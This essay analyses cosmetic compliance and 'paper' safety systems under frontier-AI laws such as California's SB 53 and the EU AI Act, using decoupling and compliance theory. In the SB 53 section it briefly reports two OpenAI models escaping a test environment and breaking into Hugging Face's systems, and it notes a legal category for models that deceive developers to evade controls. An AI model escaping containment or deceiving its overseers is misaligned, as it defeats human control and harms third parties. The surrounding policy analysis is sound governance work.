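# Cosmetic compliance and paper safety systems at frontier AI developers

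## What does meta-regulation ask of frontier AI developers?

Meta-regulation oversees how a firm regulates itself instead of prescribing its conduct directly. The regulator sets an aim, such as safe meat, and the firm designs, documents and runs controls meant to achieve it. Outsiders then check that the controls exist and work. Governments have regulated food and chemical plants along these lines since the 1990s. More recently, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted versions of this approach for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

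A familiar failure of meta-regulation is the paper system, in which a firm's documents are complete but do not govern its work. Outsiders who mostly read documents may approve such a system.

### Between direct rules and self-regulation

The legal scholar Christine Parker, in *The Open Corporation* (2002), used "meta-regulation" to mean the regulation of self-regulation. Parker wanted the law to make companies take responsibility for their own compliance while keeping their efforts open to outside challenge. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made the idea more precise in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) by classifying rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government steps in. A rule for a meat plant, for example, can dictate the equipment, cap the bacteria in the finished product, or require the plant to identify its own hazard points, set a limit at each, monitor them and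 keep a log. Coglianese and Lazer called the third kind management-based regulation because it targets the firm's planning and leaves the choice of equipment to the firm.

Coglianese and Evan Mendelson, in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (2010), describe pure self-regulation as a firm or its trade association issuing commands to itself and imposing the consequences on itself. It becomes meta-regulation when an outside regulator deliberately tries to make firms regulate themselves.

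Frontier developers have encountered all these arrangements within a few years. Some began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which was closer to a direct rule. One provision required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts it among the bill's most controversial. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which made the voluntary policies a legal duty. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier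 AI Developers* (2025) calls it a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. The federal government still prefers self-regulation, and leading AI executives met President Trump at the end of September 2026 to endorse that preference, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

SB 53 illustrates this cycle. The state sets the aim, which is to manage "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a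 model evading the control of its developer or user. The developer decides nearly everything else, including what level of ability would create such a risk, how to test for it and what to do when a test comes back positive. It writes down these decisions, carries them out and publishes a summary of the results, which officials and the public read. Nobody measures the outcome that legislators want to prevent, because there is nothing to measure until a disaster happens.

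Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited cases where firms differ too much for one rule to fit them all and where regulators can hardly measure the results. Frontier AI has both features, and the companies also hold much of the relevant expertise, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They also describe what they call an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work and one that waits may leave people exposed. They propose that companies design the controls and disclose the evidence, and that public bodies verify it. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

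The firm's knowledge advantage is also the weak point of meta-regulation. An inspector who knows less than the firm sees what the firm has recorded, such as the plan, the log of tests and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. A meat inspector can at least swab a carcass and compare the result with the log, but an official in California receives a developer's summary of a test that the developer designed and ran, and has no similar way to check it. Few people could do better. Since the Carnegie report was written, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives developers' reports.

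### What a safety framework and a system card contain

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR counted twelve in December 2025, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Despite their different names, they have much the same parts.

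A framework starts from risk categories, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each category, the developer sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards when a model reaches them. The developer then runs evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold. These tests need to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test will make a dangerous model look harmless. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get from the model, for instance filters that block requests for help with a weapon. The framework also covers governance, meaning who reviews the results, who decides, and how the company changes the policy.

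The twelve policies vary in completeness. METR found that all of them include measures to limit misuse after release, and eleven include protection of the model weights. Nine set thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it.

In biology, for example, OpenAI sets a "High" threshold at a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal advisory group approves the reasoning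 behind the thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in the cyber category and might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security in place.

Developers publish the test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. For biology, a card might cover tests like those Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These included uplift trials, which examine how much a model helps novices with a task, tests of how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. The card then gives the developer's judgement on whether the model has reached a threshold and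 which safeguards apply.

SB 53 lets a developer use its system card as the transparency report that must accompany every new frontier model. The report includes routine details, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. Because the law requires only summaries, the developer can keep its test data and methods private.

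### What the law requires as of December 2026

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) compares, for laboratory staff, the Californian and European duties. The terms given below for the two newer state laws follow Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

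| | In force | Incident reports due | Outside testing or audit | Who receives reports | Who enforces, and the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General; $1 million per violation |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators for new models, with exceptions | European AI Office | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (AI Act, Article 101) |
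| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million |

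In California, the main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in over $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The statute lists ten topics for it, among them thresholds, safeguards, security of the weights, internal governance and the risks from the company's own use of its models. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, but the statute sets no standard for any of them. A company can meet the duty with a document separate from its older safety policy, and some have written one. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

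A developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, which gives the law its force, and critics have already alleged breaches. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty clause in the 2026 code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), is the same one Newsom signed. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

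Singer and colleagues describe the law as empowering public bodies to verify what companies claim, but its text gives them little power to do so. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and it receives a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer. The Attorney General can sue. No clause lets either of them test a model, see raw results or reject a threshold as too lax. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests.

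Employees may be the better source. SB 53 forbids retaliation against risk staff who report a specific and substantial danger or a violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

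SB 53, California's AI safety law, requires developers to report only four kinds of incident. Two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if death or bodily injury results. The others are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law did not cover an episode in July 2026 in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The following month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to add a duty to monitor models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI-control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a duty might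 be needed but might also shield OpenAI from smaller competitors.

Newsom signed two auditing bills on 30 September 2026. SB 813 sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems, but the scheme is voluntary, according to the press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

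**European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other adequate means. The Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of California's. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

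The code sets stricter rules than SB 53 for how companies should check themselves. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must keep risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, and the code recommends giving them at least twenty business days before release. Independent outside evaluators must test a new model unless it is similarly safe to or safer than an existing one, or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. CSIS reports a heated dispute over this clause. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risk, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry objected that the clause went beyond the Act.

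The European AI Office can also request access to run its own evaluations, and Kodama and Chen note that companies outside the code may face more of these requests. California's officials have no equivalent power under SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, copies most of SB 53 but differs in how it checks developers. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. The new office must approve any alternative schedule for internal-use reports, and it can write regulations that add reporting or publication duties. CSIS reports that an early version also required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers, but the signed version does neither.

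Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers will have to publish redacted versions of the audit reports. Because the same companies operate nationwide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three similar state laws as a de facto national standard, which would extend the effect of the Illinois audit well beyond the state. The auditor, however, checks whether the developer complied with the law, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could expect to pass.

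## What counts as cosmetic compliance?

Cosmetic compliance means compliance structures that win a firm legal or public credit without reducing the conduct or risk they address. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec used the phrase in 2003 for corporate programmes that earn firms lighter legal treatment while changing little. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has a safety framework and a risk committee, but it is much harder to find out whether these lower the chance of a catastrophe. Sociologists, accounting scholars and safety professionals have used overlapping terms to describe several ways in which such structures fail to produce the intended result.

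### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations keep so many departments, programmes and procedures that have little bearing on daily work. They added a second explanation to the usual one, that formal structure helps managers coordinate. Laws, professions and public opinion treat certain structures as the mark of a proper organisation, so adopting them brings legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. But a general rule often fits a particular job badly, so enforcing it strictly would disrupt the work, and measuring the results would make the organisation's failures public. Many organisations therefore keep the structure and loosen its connection to the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave the details to professionals, state goals vaguely ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients") and turn inspection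 into a ceremony.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Governments and customers can inspect every car, and a court can rule that one is defective, but a court would struggle to rule that a high-school graduate was poorly educated. Meyer and Rowan put research and development units in the same category as schools. A developer's assurance that a model is safe to release also belongs in that category.

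"Decoupling" now covers two gaps. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy says. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012) drew this distinction in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* and argued that means–ends decoupling had become more common and more serious. They attributed this to pressure for accountability, which had pushed organisations to follow their policies even in areas where nobody could tell whether the policies worked. They also argued that monitoring such work makes organisations more complex, keeps them in permanent reform and draws resources away from their main goals.

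Both gaps can occur with the same practice. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofits around San Francisco and asked whether they had a strategic plan. Ninety-three had one or were writing their first. Some nonprofits never used their plans. Others planned routinely, but the planning had little connection with their purpose, and an observer who checked only whether they planned would have found nothing wrong.

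### Box-ticking, paper systems and capture

Box-ticking means carrying out required steps for the record, without regard to their purpose. The sociologist Robert Merton had earlier used the term ritualism for the attitude of people who hold on to rules after losing sight of the goals, and the criminologist John Braithwaite later applied the idea to regulation. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) explained how auditing encourages box-ticking. Politicians demanded accountability, and organisations responded by recasting their performance in forms that an auditor could check. Power argued that these demands do not fit well with what audits can deliver, and that audits often have harmful side effects on the organisations audited.

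One early sign of decoupling, according to a passage by Power that Bromley and colleagues quote, is a new unit that exists to handle the auditors and keeps their audits away from the main work. This sign will be hard to interpret in Illinois, where even a large developer that takes safety seriously will need someone to deal with the yearly auditor.

Paper systems are a long-standing complaint in occupational safety, where many industrialised countries require employers to run a systematic safety programme. According to the British Safety Council's review of Gregory Smith's book *Paper Safe*, the more a company directs its procedures at passing audits, the further they move from daily operations. Smith suggests that managers replace the usual board report with one on how well the company has actually controlled a single critical risk, such as working at height.

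Capture happens when a checking body comes to serve the interests of those it checks. In *Regulatory Capitalism*, Braithwaite (2008) sees perfect conditions for capture in patent offices, because only the applicant and the examiner are present when the office grants a patent. He proposes bringing in a third party, such as an outside academic, at least for companies with a record of abusing patents. The same reasoning applies to a developer's internal risk function, the staff and committees who check and challenge risky decisions. A release meeting may also have only two sides, the people who built the model and the people who tested it, and both work for the same executives.

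### One commitment, five links

A single example makes these failures easier to tell apart. Suppose a developer's framework says "if a model passes test T, safeguard S is in place before release". T is a set of 100 laboratory problems about dangerous viruses, and a model passes by solving at least 50, so passing is a sign of danger. S is a filter that blocks requests for help with making a pathogen. The sentence protects people only if five links hold. The table shows them in a company where everything works.

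| Link | In the invented company | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The company publishes the sentence about T and S | The framework |
| Procedure | Staff run T on the version due for release, with tools and ten attempts per problem; engineers build the filter and attack it | Instructions, staffing |
| Evidence | The model solves 62 problems; the filter stops 97 of 100 trial attacks | Score sheets, test logs |
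| Decision | Managers delay the release by two weeks until the filter is ready | Minutes, release date |
| Effect | Users who want to make a pathogen get no useful help | Very little before release; reports of misuse afterwards |

Policy–practice decoupling occurs when a developer's procedures don't carry out its commitments. For example, engineers might run test T in March, train the model further in April and release it in May without testing it again. An auditor could catch this by comparing the date on the score sheet with the date of the last training run.

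Box-ticking completes a required test but produces unreliable evidence. For example, staff might test the correct version of a model on schedule but give it only one attempt per problem and no tools. If it solves 41 problems, they can complete the form with that score, though it may understate the model's abilities. An auditor would need to know how such tests should be run, and might have no written commitment to cite, because several frameworks include no stated intention to elicit a model's full abilities.

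In the paper system, the evidence is sound but doesn't affect the decision. The staff test properly and record a correct score of 62. The managers, who promised a customer the release date a month ago, note the result in the minutes and release the model on time, with the filter still half-built. Every document exists, so an auditor will find the problem only by checking whether the score changed anything.

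Capture also damages the decision by distorting the judgement of the people who are supposed to challenge it. Say the model solves 51 problems. The head of the risk team, who has lost the last three arguments about release dates, agrees with the product team that three of the solved problems were badly worded, and removes them. The score falls to 48, so the company no longer needs the filter. The minutes record a review and an approval, and the three problems may really have been badly worded. An auditor would have to look at many such decisions to see whether doubtful cases are always decided in favour of release.

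Means–ends decoupling leaves the first four links intact. The staff test the model well, the managers wait for the filter, and the filter stops 97 of 100 trial attacks. But real users split one dangerous request into a dozen harmless-looking ones, which none of the trial attackers thought to do. The auditor finds the records in order, and they are all true. A compliance auditor checks the company against its policy, so the audit does not reveal a flaw in the policy itself. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, similarly argues that researchers need to move from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying what those programmes do for society and the environment.

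Effects are often difficult to check. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, describes fields where observers struggle to see what firms do, to connect it with outcomes and to measure those outcomes. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for timber and coffee. Researchers have variously found that such standards help, help only modestly, make no difference or are associated with worse results. If researchers disagree about the effect of a forestry label, an auditor with access to a developer's files for a few weeks is unlikely to settle whether a filter reduces the risk of a pandemic.

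Wijen also argues that closing one gap can widen the other. To stop firms from adopting a standard in name only, designers write concrete and uniform rules, attach strong incentives and spread "best practices". Such rules suit complicated problems badly and leave firms little room to think about the goal. For example, a legislature could try to end the box-ticking described above by writing T, the ten attempts and the score of 50 into law. Auditors could check compliance much more easily, but developers would keep running T after it had stopped measuring the danger. Wijen reasons from theory, using the labels as illustration, and thinks better design can reduce the trade-off but not remove it. One of Wijen's suggestions is to encourage firms to adopt a standard's goals as their own, which is close to what Parker wanted from meta-regulation.

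### What it is easily mistaken for

**Open breach.** The model passes T, and the company releases it without S and says so. The company has broken its commitment, and also the law if it is a large developer under SB 53, but it has not claimed to have a safeguard that is missing. Meyer and Rowan list open refusal among the alternatives to decoupling, along with admitting that the structure does not fit the work and promising reform. Each of these reduces an organisation's legitimacy, which is why decoupling is attractive. If the company hid the absence of S, the case would be policy–practice decoupling instead.

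**A weak standard, honestly followed.** Suppose that a model passes T only if it solves 90 problems. If it solves 62 and the company releases it without a filter, the company has kept its promise. The threshold of 90 is too high, but any reader of the framework can see and criticise it. Honest records can be useful even under poor rules. *Regulatory Capitalism* describes British nursing-home inspectors who, when they could not rely on the law, used the threat that banks might refuse to lend after seeing a damning inspection report. Compliance becomes cosmetic when the company presents its perfect record as proof that the model is safe.

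A company's filter may do well in serious tests, only for somebody to find a way round it a month after release. For that month the company carried out its policy without achieving its purpose, as in means–ends decoupling. If the company keeps looking for weaknesses, reports this one and repairs the filter, it has had an ordinary engineering failure. If it never checks again and lists the filter as a working safeguard in its next system card, it is claiming protection without grounds, and its sincere but ineffective policy has become cosmetic compliance.

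**A policy openly changed.** The company replaces "before release" with "within 60 days of release" and publishes the new text with its reasons, as California allows. Practice still matches policy, and outsiders can judge the change. A company that rewrites the sentence in January, before anyone has tested the model, has made a policy choice. If it does so the week after the model scores 62, it gets the same benefit as breaking the old policy, without a violation on its record. Developers have changed their frameworks, and comparing those changes with their earlier promises requires evidence of their conduct.

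### Does intent matter?

On one view, cosmetic compliance is a strategy in which managers knowingly keep a structure for show because it costs less than changing the business. Wijen describes how firms that adopt a voluntary standard are tempted to take the benefits without bearing the costs.

On the other view, much cosmetic compliance is unplanned. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations under identical outside pressures and found that they decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. In firms that did not coordinate their response centrally, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without a plan. Wijen lists three barriers to compliance in fields that are hard to observe: lack of attention, motivation and knowledge. Only lack of motivation resembles bad faith. Meyer and Rowan called people's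 confidence in a decoupled structure "in no way fraudulent", because those people often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. Power suggested, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), that leaving an audit trail shapes the habits of the people who leave it, which helps explain why auditing keeps growing despite its critics.

Overload could unintentionally produce the same failed test as in the invented company. Suppose two people have to test five models in one spring. A full run of T takes a week, so they give each problem one attempt and plan to return to it later. Their score sheet is identical to one from a team whose manager told them to keep the score low.

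The two cases are equally bad for the people at risk from the model, and a definition that required intent would leave out the overloaded company. It would also be hard to apply, since outsiders would have to prove intent from documents that look the same either way. Crilly and colleagues drew on 359 interviews inside and outside the firms they studied, which few regulators could match. Intent does matter for the remedy and for blame, which is why SB 53 has a good-faith exception. A large fine might deter a manager who planned the façade, but the two overworked testers need colleagues and time, and a fine might only make them fill in the forms more carefully.

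Legislators may also have mixed intentions. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the standard assumption that policymakers sincerely want the practices they promote. If a legislature mainly wanted to be seen to act, a firm with a good-looking framework may have given it what it wanted.

Strategy and overload can also occur together in one company. The two testers may have acted in good faith, but somebody above them decided that two people were enough to test five models. That person may have known how this would affect the tests, or may never have asked.

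## Why would a firm build a compliance system that changes little?

Whoever decided that two testers were enough for five models may simply have been weighing costs. The company would have had to pay for more testers, and it could publish its framework without them. Legal scholars discussed this kind of choice in the 1990s, after American law began to treat firms with compliance programmes more leniently. Some concluded that a system which changes little can be the cheapest way to get credit from outsiders for having one.

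### How the law came to reward structure

In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission issued guidelines for punishing organisations for federal crimes. Judges multiply a base fine by a factor between 0.05 and 4, so a base fine of $10 million can become anything from $500,000 to $40 million. A firm with an "effective" programme for preventing and detecting violations can cut its fine by up to 60%, provided there are no aggravating factors such as the involvement of senior managers. The early drafts offered no such discount. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* traces the discount to the defence industry, where 55 contractors had largely kept federal regulators away by adopting ethics codes after a procurement scandal in the mid-1980s. Their representatives testified to the Commission, other businesses lobbied for the discount, and the final guidelines closely resembled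 the contractors' agreement.

Other parts of American law followed. Environmental and health officials offered lower penalties to firms with effective programmes, and prosecutors considered the programmes when deciding whether to charge a firm. From 1998, employers could defend themselves against certain harassment claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment. Some lower courts accepted a written policy and a complaint procedure as proof of that care.

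Krawiec argues that a firm that profits from breaking the law can earn these rewards by copying the features of a real programme, lowering its liability while carrying on as before. A judge has to decide, usually after something has gone wrong, whether a programme was effective. The guidelines list features to look for, including a written code, training, monitoring, a way to report violations and a senior person in charge. A firm can adopt all of these without changing what it pays its managers to achieve, and a court with little time or expertise will struggle to notice. Courts also tend to compare a firm with others in its industry, so a structure that most competitors have adopted looks like reasonable care.

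Krawiec gives two reasons why a firm might want a programme that does not work. Breaking the law may be profitable because penalties are low or detection is unreliable. Managers may also collect the gains from misconduct while bearing few of the losses.

Honest firms also adopt the standard compliance programme. Somebody in any large company will eventually break the law, and a firm without the programme then risks a harsher penalty, however committed its managers are to compliance. Krawiec thinks most managers are committed. But if sincere and insincere firms have programmes that look alike, a judge can learn very little from the programme about whether a firm is sincere.

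Advisers also influence what firms buy. Executives rarely read statutes, so they learn what the law requires from lawyers, consultants and personnel specialists, who benefit when legal risk sounds serious and the remedy is something they sell. These advisers can be biased without being dishonest, because people tend to read ambiguous information in their own favour without noticing.

Krawiec's main example is the internal grievance procedure. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it. Over the next 25 years, personnel and legal journals told employers that a grievance procedure would keep complaints out of court and would impress judges if a case did reach court. Krawiec relies on a study by Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, which found little basis for either claim. The procedures had almost no effect on the number of outside complaints.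 Before 1986, employers had offered such a procedure as a defence in only thirteen discrimination cases, and only six of the courts were at all willing to consider it. Employers adopted the procedures anyway. In 1986 the Supreme Court remarked that a better procedure might have helped a bank defend itself against a harassment claim. Employers raised the defence in 116 later cases. Courts accepted in 91% of them that a well-designed procedure could protect an employer, and in 36% the procedure did protect the employer. The advice was wrong when the journals printed it but later came true, at least partly because so many employers had followed it.

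The evidence is thinner for the sentencing guidelines. From 1994 to 2001 only two organisations received the discount for an effective programme, so it seems a weak incentive for a compliance industry to develop. Krawiec replies that the courts mostly sentence small companies, which often have no programme or are ineligible because a senior manager took part in the crime. Large companies usually settle before sentencing, and their programmes count in the negotiations. This is plausible, but the size of a reward negotiated in private is hard to measure.

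SB 53 requires developers to have a framework rather than offering a discount for having one. Much of Krawiec's argument still applies, because the statute sets no standard for a framework's contents. Developers and their advisers will decide what counts as adequate, and officials may end up comparing one framework with another. Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success that voluntary policies like its own helped inform the laws of California, New York and the European Union. Those laws may well be better for it, but grievance procedures also became a legal defence after they were already industry practice.

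### Compliance as insurance

Laufer (1999) argues in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* that many companies buy just enough compliance to shift blame onto their employees, since any further spending looks inefficient. Under American law, a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do at work. If it can show that it had a sound programme and that an employee ignored it, prosecutors may treat the crime as the employee's alone. Once the blame has moved, the company has less reason to be careful, just as people with fire insurance may take fewer precautions against fire. Economists call this effect moral hazard. Laufer's "paradox of compliance" is that programmes aimed at corporate crime may lead to more crime by individual employees.

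The two testers in the company invented earlier could easily become such employees. The written procedure requires ten attempts per problem, but they made only one, and nobody had ordered them to make fewer. If the model later helps somebody make a pathogen, the company can show the procedure and point to the two people who broke it, while the manager who set the staffing level has broken no rule.

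Laufer sorts firms by how much they spend on compliance and by how far top managers quietly tolerate violations, and he treats tolerance as the more important factor. When managers tolerate violations, heavy spending only reduces misconduct from severe to moderate, but when they don't, misconduct stays limited even if the firm spends little. On this reasoning, a developer's large safety budget is weak evidence of good conduct unless outsiders also know how its executives treat people who hold up a release.

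Laufer supports parts of his argument with surveys and case histories, but his central claim, that firms spend only as much on compliance as they need to shift liability, rests on a hypothetical cost curve. He also says it would be unfair and untrue to claim that few corporations go beyond this minimum.

There is good reason to give firms some credit for compliance programmes, since a firm that polices itself will find violations it must then answer for. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compare strict liability with rules that reduce liability for firms that have compliance programmes or report wrongdoing. According to Laufer, they favour a mixture, in which a firm that polices itself gets leniency but still pays a residual penalty when misconduct occurs. This would leave the firm with some reason to care whether its programme works. Krawiec, in *Organizational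 Misconduct*, however, expects any liability rule based on compliance structures to fail, because courts and agencies know too little about whether the structures work.

### Legitimacy and the pull of what auditors can check

A firm may want a visible compliance system even when it brings no legal benefit. Frontier developers began publishing safety policies two years before California required them. Krawiec notes that compliance structures reassure employees, customers and investors as well as judges, which fits Meyer and Rowan's account of legitimacy. A published framework might help a developer win over a cautious corporate customer or recruit a researcher worried about the technology. These benefits start at publication, long before anybody can see whether the safeguards work.

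Work that outsiders can check also earns more of this credit. Once managers have rewritten their aims to suit an auditor, as Power describes, staff may work towards the rewritten aims even if nobody means to deceive. The invented company can report that its filter stopped 97 of 100 trial attacks. A week spent thinking up new attacks may produce no number to report, so a busy manager will be tempted to cancel that work first.

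### When does paper pay? An illustration

A small model shows how these incentives fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Let C be the money a firm saves by producing the documents without building the real system. With probability q, outsiders can tell the two apart, and the firm then pays a penalty F. The firm also runs some risk of a large loss L, for example after a disaster involving its model, and a real system would cut the chance of that loss by d. If the chance is p with the real system, the firm expects to pay C + pL for building it and qF + (p + d)L for not building it. The term pL appears on both sides and cancels, so the paper system is cheaper when

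C > qF + dL.

Suppose a firm can save $50 million by building a cosmetic compliance system instead of a real one. If it has an even chance of being caught and fined $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, the expected penalty is $0.5 million and the net saving is $49.5 million. If the firm also risks a $1 billion loss, the real system is worth the extra money only if it cuts the chance of that loss by more than 4.95 percentage points, for instance from 6% to 1%.

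| Cost saved (C) | Chance of detection (q) | Penalty (F) | Firm's loss (L) | Real system pays only if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.5 | $1 million | $1 billion | 4.95 points |
| $50 million | 1 | $1 million | $1 billion | 4.9 points |
| $50 million | 0.5 | $20 million | $1 billion | 4 points |
| $50 million | 1 | $20 million | $1 billion | 3 points |
| $50 million | 0.5 | $100 million | $1 billion | 0 |
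| $50 million | 0.5 | $1 million | $10 billion | 0.495 points |
| $5 billion | 0.5 | $1 million | $1 billion | It never pays |

Better detection achieves almost nothing while the penalty is $1 million, because even certain detection moves the threshold by only 0.05 of a point. With a penalty of $20 million, the same improvement moves it by a full point. A legislature that improves inspection without raising the fine, or raises the fine without improving inspection, may therefore achieve little. The European maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $300 million for a firm with a turnover of $10 billion. A one-in-six chance of paying that much would cancel the whole saving, even if the real system did nothing to prevent disasters.

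A larger loss also favours the real system, but the firm counts only its own losses. No company can lose more than it has, and most of the victims of a pandemic would have no connection with the developer whose model contributed to it. If a disaster cost the world $100 billion, including $1 billion for the firm, the real system would be worth its $50 million to the world whenever it cut the risk by more than 0.05 percentage points. The firm would want it only if it cut the risk by more than 4.95 points. Between those two figures, the firm does better with the paper system, and the public bears the risk.

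In the bottom row of the table, the real system costs $5 billion, so no reduction in the chance of a $1 billion loss can justify it financially. Keeping a promise to halt development until very demanding safeguards are ready could easily cost that much, so the strictest commitments may create the strongest temptation to comply only on paper.

### Pressure under Anthropic's earlier policy

Holden Karnofsky has described something close to this at Anthropic. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such safety policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its policy that the company published in February 2026. That month, speaking only for himself, he explained how the earlier version had affected people's incentives.

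Most people understood Anthropic's earlier policy to require that, at its higher thresholds, the company protect its models' weights against state-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach two of those thresholds within two years, one for help with weapons and the other for automating AI research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought a unilateral pause would badly damage the company and bring the public little discernible benefit, since he did not expect competitors to stop.

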